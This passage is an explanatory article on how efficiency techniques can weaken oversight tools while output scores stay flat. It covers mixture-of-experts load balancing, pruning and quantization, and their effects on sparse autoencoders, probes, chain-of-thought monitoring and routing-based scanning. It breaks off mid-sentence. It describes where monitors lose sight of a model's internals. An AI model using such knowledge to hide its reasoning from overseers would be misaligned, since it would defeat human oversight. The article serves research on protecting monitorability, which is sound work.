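# How efficiency objectives in training and compression can make AI models harder to interpret

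## What overseers read in a model, and why efficiency changes can disturb it

Large language models are expensive to train and run. Developers reduce the cost in many ways, such as balancing load across a model's sub-networks, removing weights, lowering numerical precision, training small models on the outputs of large ones, and rewarding short reasoning. Each of these is an efficiency objective, a loss term, reward or compression step meant to cut the cost of training or running a model. Developers usually judge the result by cost and the quality of the answers. People who oversee models also depend on interpretability properties, which are characteristics that help them understand a model, such as clean internal signals or informative written reasoning. An efficiency objective can damage these properties while the usual quality scores stay flat or improve.

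A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that stay fixed once training ends. As the model processes a text, it produces activations, temporary numbers that pass from layer to layer. A neuron is a single unit in a layer and has one activation at a time.

### What people inspect

Oversight would be much easier if each neuron stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the color red and another only for a dog snout. Some neurons in real networks come close to this, but they seem to be rare in large language models, where most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that stand for recognizable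 concepts. A direction is a particular mix of neuron activations. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". No one has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature, and the paper offers three working definitions without committing to any. Still, if people can name and locate a feature, they can tell which concept is active at a given point in a computation.

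The leading explanation for the muddled neurons is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons. Similar ideas appeared earlier in neuroscience and in the mathematics of compressed sensing, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration in a neural network. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then recover it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training penalized errors on important features more heavily. With two dimensions and five features that were always active, the network kept the two most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning zero most of the time, it stored more than two, at angles that let each leak a little into the others. Sparse features are rarely active together,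 so the leakage causes little error, and the ReLU filters some of it out.

A layer can contain both neurons that respond to a single feature and neurons that respond to several. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may give its most important or frequent features their own neurons and compress the others. This does not require an efficiency objective. Elhage and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the results from toy models carry over to large ones. If they do, ordinary training in a limited space already favors storing features in ways that people find hard to read.

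To separate the features that a model has packed together, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns an activation vector x into feature strengths z = f(Ex + c), nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Dz + b. Training minimizes the error ‖x − x̂‖² and enforces sparsity, either through a penalty on the size of z or, in a TopK SAE, by keeping only the k largest entries. Each column of D is a candidate feature. Auditors can use SAEs when they don't know beforehand which concepts to look for.

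Probes do a narrower job. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, averages the results over the text and flags the text if the average exceeds a threshold. Because the model has already computed the activations, a probe adds very little computation and can screen every request live. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that their best probes roughly matched language models prompted to do the same screening, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs against cyber misuse of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that also uses activation probes, as its first layer. Probes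 are brittle, though. In the Gemini work, probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones.

A circuit is the set of parts of a model that together carry out a task, and overseers can study circuits to investigate how the model arrived at an output. Most such work is still local. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) contrasts attribution graphs, which explain a model's behavior on one specific example, with a global circuit analysis that would let people reason about the model more broadly. Mixture-of-experts models also have a router, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If the experts specialize, overseers can use the record of this routing as an easily obtained label for the kind of input the model is handling.

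People or other AI systems can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, without special tools and check it for intent to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described this opportunity as promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their development decisions affect it. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behavior from its chain of thought.

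*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that draws on interviews with 25 experts, ranks the chain of thought as currently the most informative of these sources for monitoring. Simple probes are entering production, but more advanced methods for looking inside a model remain experimental. If that ranking is right, damage to written reasoning would harm oversight most in the near term, while damage to features and circuits would mainly weaken backup methods that are not ready yet.

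### Why output scores miss the damage

Standard release tests for a cheaper model measure only its outputs. One common score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The other usual test is accuracy on benchmark questions.

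Scores of this kind do not determine a model's internal structure. Elhage and colleagues prove this for word embeddings. If one multiplies the embedding x by an invertible matrix M and replaces the next layer's weights W with WM⁻¹, the internal numbers change, but every output stays the same because (WM⁻¹)(Mx) equals Wx. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that outputs also stay the same if one reorders the neurons in a layer along with their connections or, in a ReLU network, scales a neuron's input up and its output down by the same factor.

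Those changes are fairly harmless, because the same features are still there in new places. Superposition raises a more worrying possibility. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger, sparser one that represents the same features without interference. If so, two networks could give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same benchmark scores, even though one has a neuron for each feature and the other has many features sharing neurons.

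Different internal arrangements of a model can have the same task loss, and an added objective may favor one over another. Suppose a developer minimizes L = L_task + λL_cost, where L_cost measures whatever resource the developer wants to save. Of two arrangements with the same task loss, the one that uses less of that resource has the lower total loss. Neither term measures legibility, so training does not penalize the more efficient arrangement if it happens to be harder to read. L_cost could also favor a more readable arrangement, so the effect of each efficiency objective on legibility needs to be measured separately.

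At least one study has clearly measured a model's internal features changing while its score improved. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to 7 bits and read the activations of both versions with the same SAE on the same text. Perplexity improved by 5.6 percent, but 18.7 percent of the active features no longer closely tracked their original activity (correlation of 0.9 or less). A developer who checked only perplexity would have concluded that rounding slightly improved the model.

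Duan's experiment concerns compression applied to a finished model, as most pruning and quantization is. Load balancing, length rewards, distillation and low-precision training act while the model is still learning. Much of the evidence concerns compression after training, probably because that evidence is easier to get. The uncompressed model serves as the baseline, whereas isolating the effect of a training objective takes a second training run without it. But the argument about choosing among equal arrangements applies most directly to training, since compression starts from one arrangement and disturbs it. Duan's result is therefore good evidence that perplexity can miss an internal change, but weak evidence about which arrangement a training objective would produce.

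There is more evidence about how training itself affects written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two proxies: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how controllable its chain of thought is. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise controllability. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. Most of these factors are general parts of training rather than efficiency objectives, so the study does not isolate the effect of making models more efficient. It does suggest that perplexity can improve while conditions for oversight get worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to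 monitor* (2026) likewise reports, from pre-release tests, that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

### Tool mismatch and loss of legibility

When an interpretability tool gives worse readings after an efficiency change, the fault may lie with the tool or with the model. Tool mismatch means that a tool fitted to the original model reads the changed model badly, though a refitted tool might read it well. The matrix example above is purely tool mismatch. A probe with weights w computed wᵀx on the original network, but on the altered network it computes wᵀMx, which may be meaningless. Replacing w with (M⁻¹)ᵀw restores every original score exactly. Refitting the tool fixes the mismatch, but it takes some data and computing, and somebody has to notice the problem first.

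Loss of legibility means that the changed model is harder to interpret even with new tools fitted to it. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) set the smallest half of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, to zero and then trained new SAEs on it. The share of the model's activity that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose from 0.356 to 0.487. Refitting cannot help, since these SAEs were already new, so the developer has to compress less, compress differently or accept the loss.

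The Llama case fits the definition, but it is weaker evidence that damage can go unnoticed, because perplexity rose from 17.7 to 2,583 and any standard test would have caught that. Reconstruction error is also an imperfect proxy for legibility. In Gemma 3 1B, another small Google model, Borobia and colleagues found that the error of new SAEs fell from 0.367 to 0.241 under the heaviest pruning, when perplexity had passed 110,000. A model that badly damaged may have less internal activity to reconstruct. Duan's 18.7 percent figure comes from an SAE that stayed frozen throughout, so it could reflect a mismatch between the SAE and the altered model, a loss of legibility, or both.

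### How reliable the autoencoders are

Telling the two kinds of damage apart requires refitting the tool, but refitting an SAE can produce different features even if the model hasn't changed. Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would list all of a model's features and so allow checks such as whether it will ever lie. Paulo and Belrose tested the assumption behind that hope by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 30 percent of features were shared on Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of features appeared in just one SAE. Many of these unmatched features had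 sensible interpretations.

Later work makes this look less arbitrary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that about 52 percent of features recurred in nearly every run and about 10 percent in almost none. The unstable features fired less often, tended to track surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, and had little effect on the model's predictions. Together they occupied much the same region of activation space from run to run, which suggests that different SAEs often divide the same region in different ways. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 percent. Older SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty learned far more consistent features across runs, but reconstructed the activations less well.

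The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to the reference with relatively little data, but on Gemma-2-2B the fraction of strictly matched features was only 2 percent at 5 million tokens and 29 percent at 50 million. This may partly explain why Borobia and colleagues, who used 1.5 million tokens, could match fewer than 4 percent of features across seeds on the same model. They matched more than half when they compared original and lightly pruned models using a single reference seed, so changing the seed apparently disturbed their dictionaries more than light pruning did.

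Good scores may not even mean that an SAE has found real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely, as they do in real models. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. On real models, SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well on standard tests as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also collects cases in which simpler methods do better, including logistic regression outperforming SAE-based probes.

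SAEs remain useful for comparing an original model with a changed one, provided that the researcher first measures how much two SAEs differ on the original model alone. If a new seed reduces the number of matched features as much as pruning does, the drop after pruning is little evidence that pruning caused it. Duan avoids the seed problem by using one frozen SAE for both models, but this method cannot show whether a new SAE would have worked just as well on the rounded model.

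## Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model saves money only if the work is spread fairly evenly over its experts, so developers add a training objective that rewards an even spread. Researchers have compared otherwise similar models trained with different versions of this objective. Such comparisons are scarce in research on training objectives. One widespread version kept experts from specializing in recognizable subjects such as code or mathematics, and made the models slightly worse at predicting text.

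### Routing and uneven load

A standard language model sends every token through one large block of neurons in each layer. An MoE layer instead has N blocks, usually smaller, called experts. The router computes a score for each expert from the token's activation vector x and converts the scores into probabilities. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities: y = Σ pᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), where the sum covers only the chosen experts. DeepSeek (2024) reports that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token.

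Nothing in this procedure keeps the load even. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems that follow. One is routing collapse, in which the router keeps choosing the same few experts and the rest get too little training to become useful. The favored experts improve faster, so the router tends to choose them even more. The other is wasted hardware. Developers place the experts of a large model on different chips, and a layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. If one chip gets twice the average load, most of the others sit idle for about half the time.

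### The balancing loss

The usual remedy is an extra loss term:

L_balance = N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's mean routing probability over the same tokens. This term is the L_cost in the total loss L_task + λL_cost, and developers keep its weight λ small.

The result depends on which tokens the averages include. For example, a layer might have four experts and send each token to one of them, with a router confident enough that P equals f. The router splits the tokens of a code batch evenly between experts 1 and 2, and those of an equally large prose batch evenly between experts 3 and 4.

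| Tokens counted | Shares of experts 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Code batch alone | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2 |
| Prose batch alone | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2 |
| Both batches together | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 × (4 × 1/16) = 1 |

When code and prose each go to their own experts, the loss is 2 if the developer computes it for each batch and averages the results. With the same routing, the loss is 1, the lowest possible value when P equals f, if the developer pools the two batches first. The router can lower the per-batch loss to 1 only by spreading code evenly over all four experts and doing the same with prose. Nobody can then tell from the choice of expert whether a token came from code or prose.

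The gradients also show that the per-batch loss penalizes specialization by subject, while the pooled loss doesn't. Because fᵢ comes from counting tokens, which has no gradient, training acts on the loss only through P, and the slope with respect to Pᵢ is N × fᵢ. In the code batch alone, the slope is 2 for experts 1 and 2 and 0 for experts 3 and 4, so training pushes code tokens toward the prose experts. With both batches pooled, the slope is 1 for every expert, which produces no net push because a token's probabilities add up to 1.

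### Widening the count

Developers mostly ended up with the per-batch version because of how they split up the work. A large training run divides each batch among many chips, and each chip handles a micro-batch of a few text sequences. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that most open-source training frameworks computed the loss on each micro-batch and then averaged the results. Developers also often fill a micro-batch with text from a single domain, which is close to the code and prose example.

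Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, proposed that the chips share their expert counts, so that f describes the whole batch while each chip keeps its own P. In the example, the code batch would then have a loss of 4 × (¼ × ½ + ¼ × ½) = 1. The chips exchange only one number per expert, so this adds little communication. If there are too few chips to hold the whole batch, a running tally over successive micro-batches gives nearly the same result.

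Researchers trained models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, varying how many sequences the load-balancing loss used to count the tokens sent to each expert. They then measured how often each expert processed tokens from held-out code, mathematics and English literature. An even spread would give every expert in these models a selection frequency of roughly 0.06 or lower. With micro-batch counts, no expert exceeded 0.15 in any domain, and the frequencies on literature were mostly equal. With whole-batch counts, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics.

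Prediction also improved when the counts covered more sequences. On the smallest model, going from 4 sequences to 512 lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.038 and raised accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 41.6 to 43.5 percent. Counting over 32 sequences was enough for about four fifths of the perplexity gain. On the 43-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 5.862 to 5.779.

A wider count could help just because it covers more tokens, which makes the estimate of f less noisy. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed f from a random sample of the whole batch that was only as large as a micro-batch but kept the whole batch's variety. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full count, so variety explains nearly all of the gain. The published results for this control cover benchmark scores and perplexity but not selection frequencies, so they don't directly show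 that variety also causes the specialization, although the arithmetic of the loss makes that a natural inference.

Cutting the weight of the micro-batch loss to a half or an eighth didn't solve the problem, and moved perplexity only to 8.154 and 8.159. Switching to the whole-batch count partway through training helped less the later it happened. In runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.199 with the whole-batch count throughout, 7.283 with a switch at step 10,000, 7.322 with a switch at step 50,000, and 7.383 with no switch. Routing seems to settle early, so a developer who wants specialized experts probably has to choose the balancing scope before training starts.

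Balancing the load over the whole batch slowed training of the 43-billion-parameter model by 5.8 percent, because the load could still be uneven at any one moment. Adding back a micro-batch loss at one hundredth of the weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6 percent and lost little of the gain, with a perplexity of 5.795. Developers could therefore get more specialized experts and better predictions together while slowing training by less than 3 percent.

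The evidence for specialization is weaker than the evidence for better predictions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on how often each expert was selected and did not validate specialization more rigorously. An expert selected often for mathematical text might respond to mathematical content, or just to digits and operators, which are common in such text. They found that three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most frequently selected experts, and that these hardly overlapped with the experts selected most for code. This could reflect specialization by subject or by script.

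### Balancing with a bias instead of a loss

Wang, Gao and colleagues had already removed the extra balancing loss. Their method gives each expert a bias bᵢ and chooses the k experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the routing score. After each batch, the training program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed step and raises the bias of every underloaded one. The bias affects only which experts the router selects, while the original score still sets the weight of each expert's output. The balancing adds no gradient that could conflict with learning to predict text.

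Perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50 in the model with 1 billion parameters and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the model with 3 billion. The load also became much more even. In the smaller model, the busiest expert received 72 percent more than the average load under the balancing loss and 4 percent more with the bias.

DeepSeek adopted this method for V3. It compared two 16-billion-parameter models, one trained with a balancing loss and the other with biases, on three domains of the Pile, a public collection of text. The experts in the model with biases were more specialized across its layers, although DeepSeek shows this in charts of expert load and gives no summary statistic. The models also differed in the scope of balancing, because the loss worked on each sequence and the biases followed the load over the whole batch.

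In experiments by DeepSeek and by Qiu and colleagues, most of the difference in prediction quality came from how much data the balancing method counts over, and less from whether it uses a loss or a bias. In DeepSeek's 1-billion-parameter models, validation loss was 2.258 with a per-sequence balancing loss, and 2.253 with either biases or a balancing loss computed over the whole batch. Qiu and colleagues found that biases updated from micro-batch counts gave a perplexity of 8.521, worse than the ordinary micro-batch loss, while biases updated from whole-batch counts gave 8.080.

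The bias method doesn't always outperform the standard balancing loss. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) trained models with 10.3 billion parameters, which averaged 0.643 accuracy on seven benchmarks with the bias method and 0.663 with the standard loss. Biases also did worse at a smaller scale, at both update speeds they tried. This is evidence that biases don't reliably improve on the standard loss, but it doesn't test the argument for a wider count, because they did not vary the scope of the standard loss. Their own method, which gives extra weight to the prediction errors of experts that perform badly, scored 0.677 and strengthened the association between experts and domains.

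### Which models use which method

Load-balancing methods are best documented for open models. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods used in several of them and treats domain specialization as an expected result of current training. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey, adds that DeepSeek-V3 keeps a very weak balancing loss for each sequence, so it is wrong to describe the model as having none. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the methods for three more models.

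| Model | Balancing method | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMoE (an early open model) | Loss over each micro-batch | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Loss over the whole batch | Xu and colleagues, Li |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Biases over the whole batch, plus a very weak loss over each sequence | DeepSeek |
| Kimi-VL | Biases | Xu and colleagues |
| Moonlight, Trinity Mini | Biases | Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick |
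| gpt-oss-20b | Balancing loss | Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick |

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of load balancing, because the models differ in too many other ways. For example, the experts in Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, show little specialization by subject. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to micro-batch balancing, while Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think it more likely that the experts began as copies of one block from a dense model. Both explanations are plausible, and only controlled training runs can distinguish between them.

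### Losses that reward specialization

A wider count only stops penalizing specialization, and several groups have added losses that reward it. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuning, where specialization and balancing conflict more sharply because the data are often narrow. One of its losses penalizes overlap between the directions of experts' outputs when several experts process the same token. A second loss rewards the router for giving an expert very different scores on different tokens. On three models of about 16 billion parameters, the two losses reduced expert overlap by up to 45 percent and raised accuracy on most tasks, while the load stayed about as even as before.

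Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, use a similar penalty during pretraining as well. For each pair of experts that process the same token, they add the squared cosine similarity of the experts' internal activations to the loss. They show that this similarity equals the similarity between the updates that the two experts' output weights receive from that token, so experts learn different things if their activations point in different directions. Another loss encourages tokens to follow consistent paths of experts across layers. Together the two losses lowered perplexity by up to about 2.7 percent.

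Both groups also argue mathematically that balance and specialization are compatible. Guo and colleagues show that a router can give every expert the same total weight and still make sharper distinctions for each token. Hu and colleagues prove that experts can be perfectly balanced and also orthogonal, meaning that their activations have no direction in common.

Experts can also specialize by subject while the load stays balanced. Suppose each subject gets s × N of the N experts, where s is its share of all tokens, and its tokens are spread evenly over those experts. Every expert then receives exactly 1/N of all tokens, all from one subject. This is exact only if s × N is a whole number for every subject, but with a hundred or more experts the rounding hardly matters.

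Such arguments prove that a balanced and specialized arrangement exists, but not that training will find it. The arrangement is also balanced only over the whole mix of text. A batch that contains only code can't be spread evenly across all the experts if some are reserved for prose. Balance and specialization therefore conflict whenever the hardware needs an even load at each moment, including after release, when users may send mostly code for an hour.

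Developers can handle uneven load in the hardware instead of in the loss. DeepSeek runs extra copies of busy experts when it serves V3. *Function Over Form* (2026) combines a similar system of copies with a loss that uses routing statistics to encourage specialization. It reports a more even load than with traditional balancing and no drop in quality.

These losses don't all make a model easier to interpret. Experts with orthogonal outputs do different things, but people may not be able to say what each one does. The loss in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) comes closer to making experts interpretable because it uses domain labels to guide what each one learns. An overseer would at least know which categories the developer had tried to assign to the experts.

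### Whether people can understand specialized experts

A developer who uses the wider count may get experts that respond strongly to mathematics, but recent work gives good reasons to doubt that this makes the model easier to understand.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They used a language model to describe each feature briefly, then grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features would fall into a single cluster. On average they fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, an open research model. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts have some thematic coherence, but much less than a label like "mathematics expert" implies. The exact numbers depend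 on the SAE and the clustering, but those choices can't easily explain the gap between 1 and 11 clusters.

This is compatible with the selection frequencies in the Qwen experiments, which show how often each expert is used for a subject but not what else it does. An expert can process a fifth of all mathematical tokens and still handle several unrelated things in other text.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixture. The first is that load balancing over small batches forces the router to divide a single subject among many experts. The second resembles superposition in neurons: subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, so training may favor experts that combine unrelated subjects. If the first is the main cause, balancing over larger batches should produce more coherent experts, but if the second is, experts will stay mixed however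 the developer balances them. Lasy and colleagues argue for both on theoretical grounds and did not train models to compare them. Repeating the measurement on Qiu and colleagues' pairs of models would help settle the question.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick are more pessimistic. A router is a linear map, so tokens with similar activation vectors get similar scores and go to similar experts. In their view, specialization comes from how a model arranges its activations, and understanding the experts is at least as hard as understanding those activations.

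Their analysis also suggests how small-batch balancing can make a router ignore a text's subject. They write each activation vector in a batch as h = μ + ξ, where μ is the part that all the tokens share and ξ is the part that differs. They prove for a simplified case that a router which nearly minimizes the balancing loss must ignore μ, because a shared part pushes every token toward the same experts. In a batch that contains only code, μ would presumably include whatever marks the text as code. Consistent with this, the router of gpt-oss-20b suppressed the shared direction in its deeper layers, while the routers of Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which balance with biases, did not. This comparison is only weak support, because Trinity Mini was also trained with a different optimizer and its activations did not grow more alike with depth.

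Several of their observations suggest that expert choices are hard to interpret in any case. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60 percent, no more than for entirely different questions. The experts a model used while reading a prompt did not predict which ones it used while writing the answer. In deeper layers, unrelated texts sometimes activated nearly identical experts. An overseer who labeled a request by its routing could therefore get different labels at different layers, or before and after the model began to answer.

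There is also evidence that individual experts can have interpretable roles. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies extremely small experts, each of which can write to only one direction. It classifies 15 percent of them as specialists in a single concept, from categories such as time, geography and finance, and finds that intervening on experts changes the model's output in the expected way. These experts are far simpler than those in the models above, and most were still not clear specialists. Other researchers report that individual neurons respond to fewer unrelated concepts in MoE models than in dense models, but this does not establish whether the same is true of whole experts.

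Xu and colleagues show that a rough label can be useful even if it doesn't explain how an expert works. They compared how often each expert was active on school mathematics problems and on general instructions, and labeled an expert as mathematical if the difference exceeded 0.3. They then raised the routing scores of these experts while models solved problems from images. Accuracy improved by up to 3.17 percent, so the labels evidently picked out experts that help with mathematical reasoning.

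Li asks whether a single expert is the right unit to interpret. Groups of experts that tend to activate together, possibly across several layers, may match recognizable topics better. If so, measurements on single experts could understate how much an overseer might learn from the complete routing record.

### Whether anyone uses expert identity for oversight

The published examples are few and experimental. The closest is *RouteScan* (2026), which tries to detect harmful prompts from traces that routing leaves in the hardware, without access to the prompt, the answer or the model's activations. On OLMoE, the number of processor threads that each expert launched rose in proportion to the number of tokens it received, so someone observing only the chips could reconstruct each expert's load. A linear classifier found a clear direction in these patterns that separated harmful prompts from harmless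 ones. The same leak is a privacy risk. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research in which expert use revealed information about users' queries.

Knowing which experts are active can also help with safety training. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) identifies the experts that are unusually active during attacks on a model's safeguards and fine-tunes only those. As a control, it also fine-tunes an equal number of randomly chosen experts. Tuning random experts often stopped the targeted attack too, but it made the model refuse many more harmless requests, with increases of 0.22 to 0.72 on XSTest, a benchmark for such refusals. It also damaged general performance more. Knowing which experts to change therefore made the repair more precise.

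Neither method requires people to know what an expert does. RouteScan learns which routing patterns go with harm, much as a probe does with activations. Such a classifier might work well even if every expert handled unrelated features, so it is unclear how much domain specialization would help it. Micro-batch balancing also removes information about the text's subject only from the routing record. A model that predicts code well must still represent somewhere that its input is code, and a probe on its activations could probably recover this.

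Micro-batch balancing has therefore probably done little practical harm to oversight so far. It removed an easily obtained label that few overseers were using and that would have been less informative than it looked. A direct test would be to run an audit like RouteScan's on two models that differ only in the scope of their balancing loss, and compare how reliably it detects harmful prompts in each.

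## Pruning: removing weights from a model that has already been interpreted

Pruning sets some of a finished model's weights to zero. The zeros take less memory to store, and with suitable software or chips the model can skip the multiplications that involve them. The share of weights that are zero is called sparsity. Researchers may have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a model and found features they want to monitor before a developer prunes it, so the developer needs to know whether those SAEs still work afterward. In published experiments, the answer depends heavily on how the developer chooses which weights to remove. Removing the smallest weights often damages SAE readings badly, while choosing them using the model's activations as well as weight size usually does much less damage.

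### How three methods choose the weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Let ΔW be the resulting change in a weight matrix, with entry −w for each removed weight w and zero elsewhere. For a given number of removed weights, magnitude pruning minimizes the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. It uses only the weights, so it needs no data.

A small weight can still matter if its input is large. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces Wanda (for "weights and activations"), a method that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, estimated from a small sample of text, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. This minimizes the sum of w² × E[x²] over the removed weights, where w is a weight, x is its input and E denotes an average. Wanda compares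 each weight only with others that feed the same neuron, so every neuron loses the same share of its inputs. In language models, this worked better than comparing weights across a whole layer, but it did not in image classifiers.

*SparseGPT* (2023) introduced a method that tries to minimize the change in a layer's output directly. It uses the correlations between inputs and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score reduces to Wanda's if one ignores those correlations and drops a small stabilizing term. Wanda avoids inverting a large matrix, which can make scoring 300 times faster.

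Removing half the weights of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, lowered its mean accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0 percent to 46.9 percent with magnitude pruning, 54.2 percent with Wanda and 54.9 percent with SparseGPT. In LLaMA-2 70B, which is ten times larger, Wanda and SparseGPT reduced accuracy by almost nothing. The experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used models of 9 billion parameters or fewer, so they may overstate the damage that pruning does in larger models.

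They also used a simple form of pruning that sets scattered weights to zero, with no further training. Some developers instead remove whole parts of a model and then train what remains on the original's outputs, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes for a Polish model. Such training could reorganize the model's features, a possibility the experiments below don't test.

### Perturbation energy

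Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, link pruning to SAE error through a quantity they call perturbation energy. A layer with weights W turns an input vector x into an output y = Wx. After pruning, the output is y′ = (W + ΔW)x, so it has shifted by δ = ΔWx. Perturbation energy is the average squared length of this shift:

ε² = E‖ΔWx‖² = E[xᵀΔWᵀΔWx] = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), where Σ = E[xxᵀ]

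The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last step holds because xᵀMx is a sum of terms Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, and averaging replaces each product xᵢxⱼ with its mean, Σᵢⱼ. The diagonal entries of Σ are therefore the mean squares of the inputs.

The three methods differ in how much of Σ they use. Magnitude pruning in effect replaces Σ with the identity matrix, as if all inputs were equally large and unrelated. Wanda uses only the diagonal, and SparseGPT uses the full matrix.

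Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input with mean square 100 and a weight of 0.5 on an input with mean square 1. Removing the 0.1 weight causes a mean squared change of 0.1² × 100 = 1 in the neuron's weighted sum of inputs. Removing the 0.5 weight causes a mean squared change of 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight because it is smaller, while Wanda removes the 0.5 weight, so magnitude pruning causes four times the mean squared change.

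Correlated inputs give SparseGPT a further advantage. If the large input is always exactly ten times the small one, the neuron's output is (0.1 × 10 + 0.5) = 1.5 times the small input. SparseGPT can remove the 0.5 weight and raise the other from 0.1 to 0.15, which leaves the output unchanged and the energy at zero. Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weight, so its energy stays at 0.25.

The energy also limits how much worse an old SAE can get. Let f(y) be the SAE's reconstruction of y, and suppose that f never moves more than L times as far as its input does. Pruning moves the vector that the SAE should reconstruct by ‖δ‖ and moves the reconstruction by at most L‖δ‖. By the triangle inequality,

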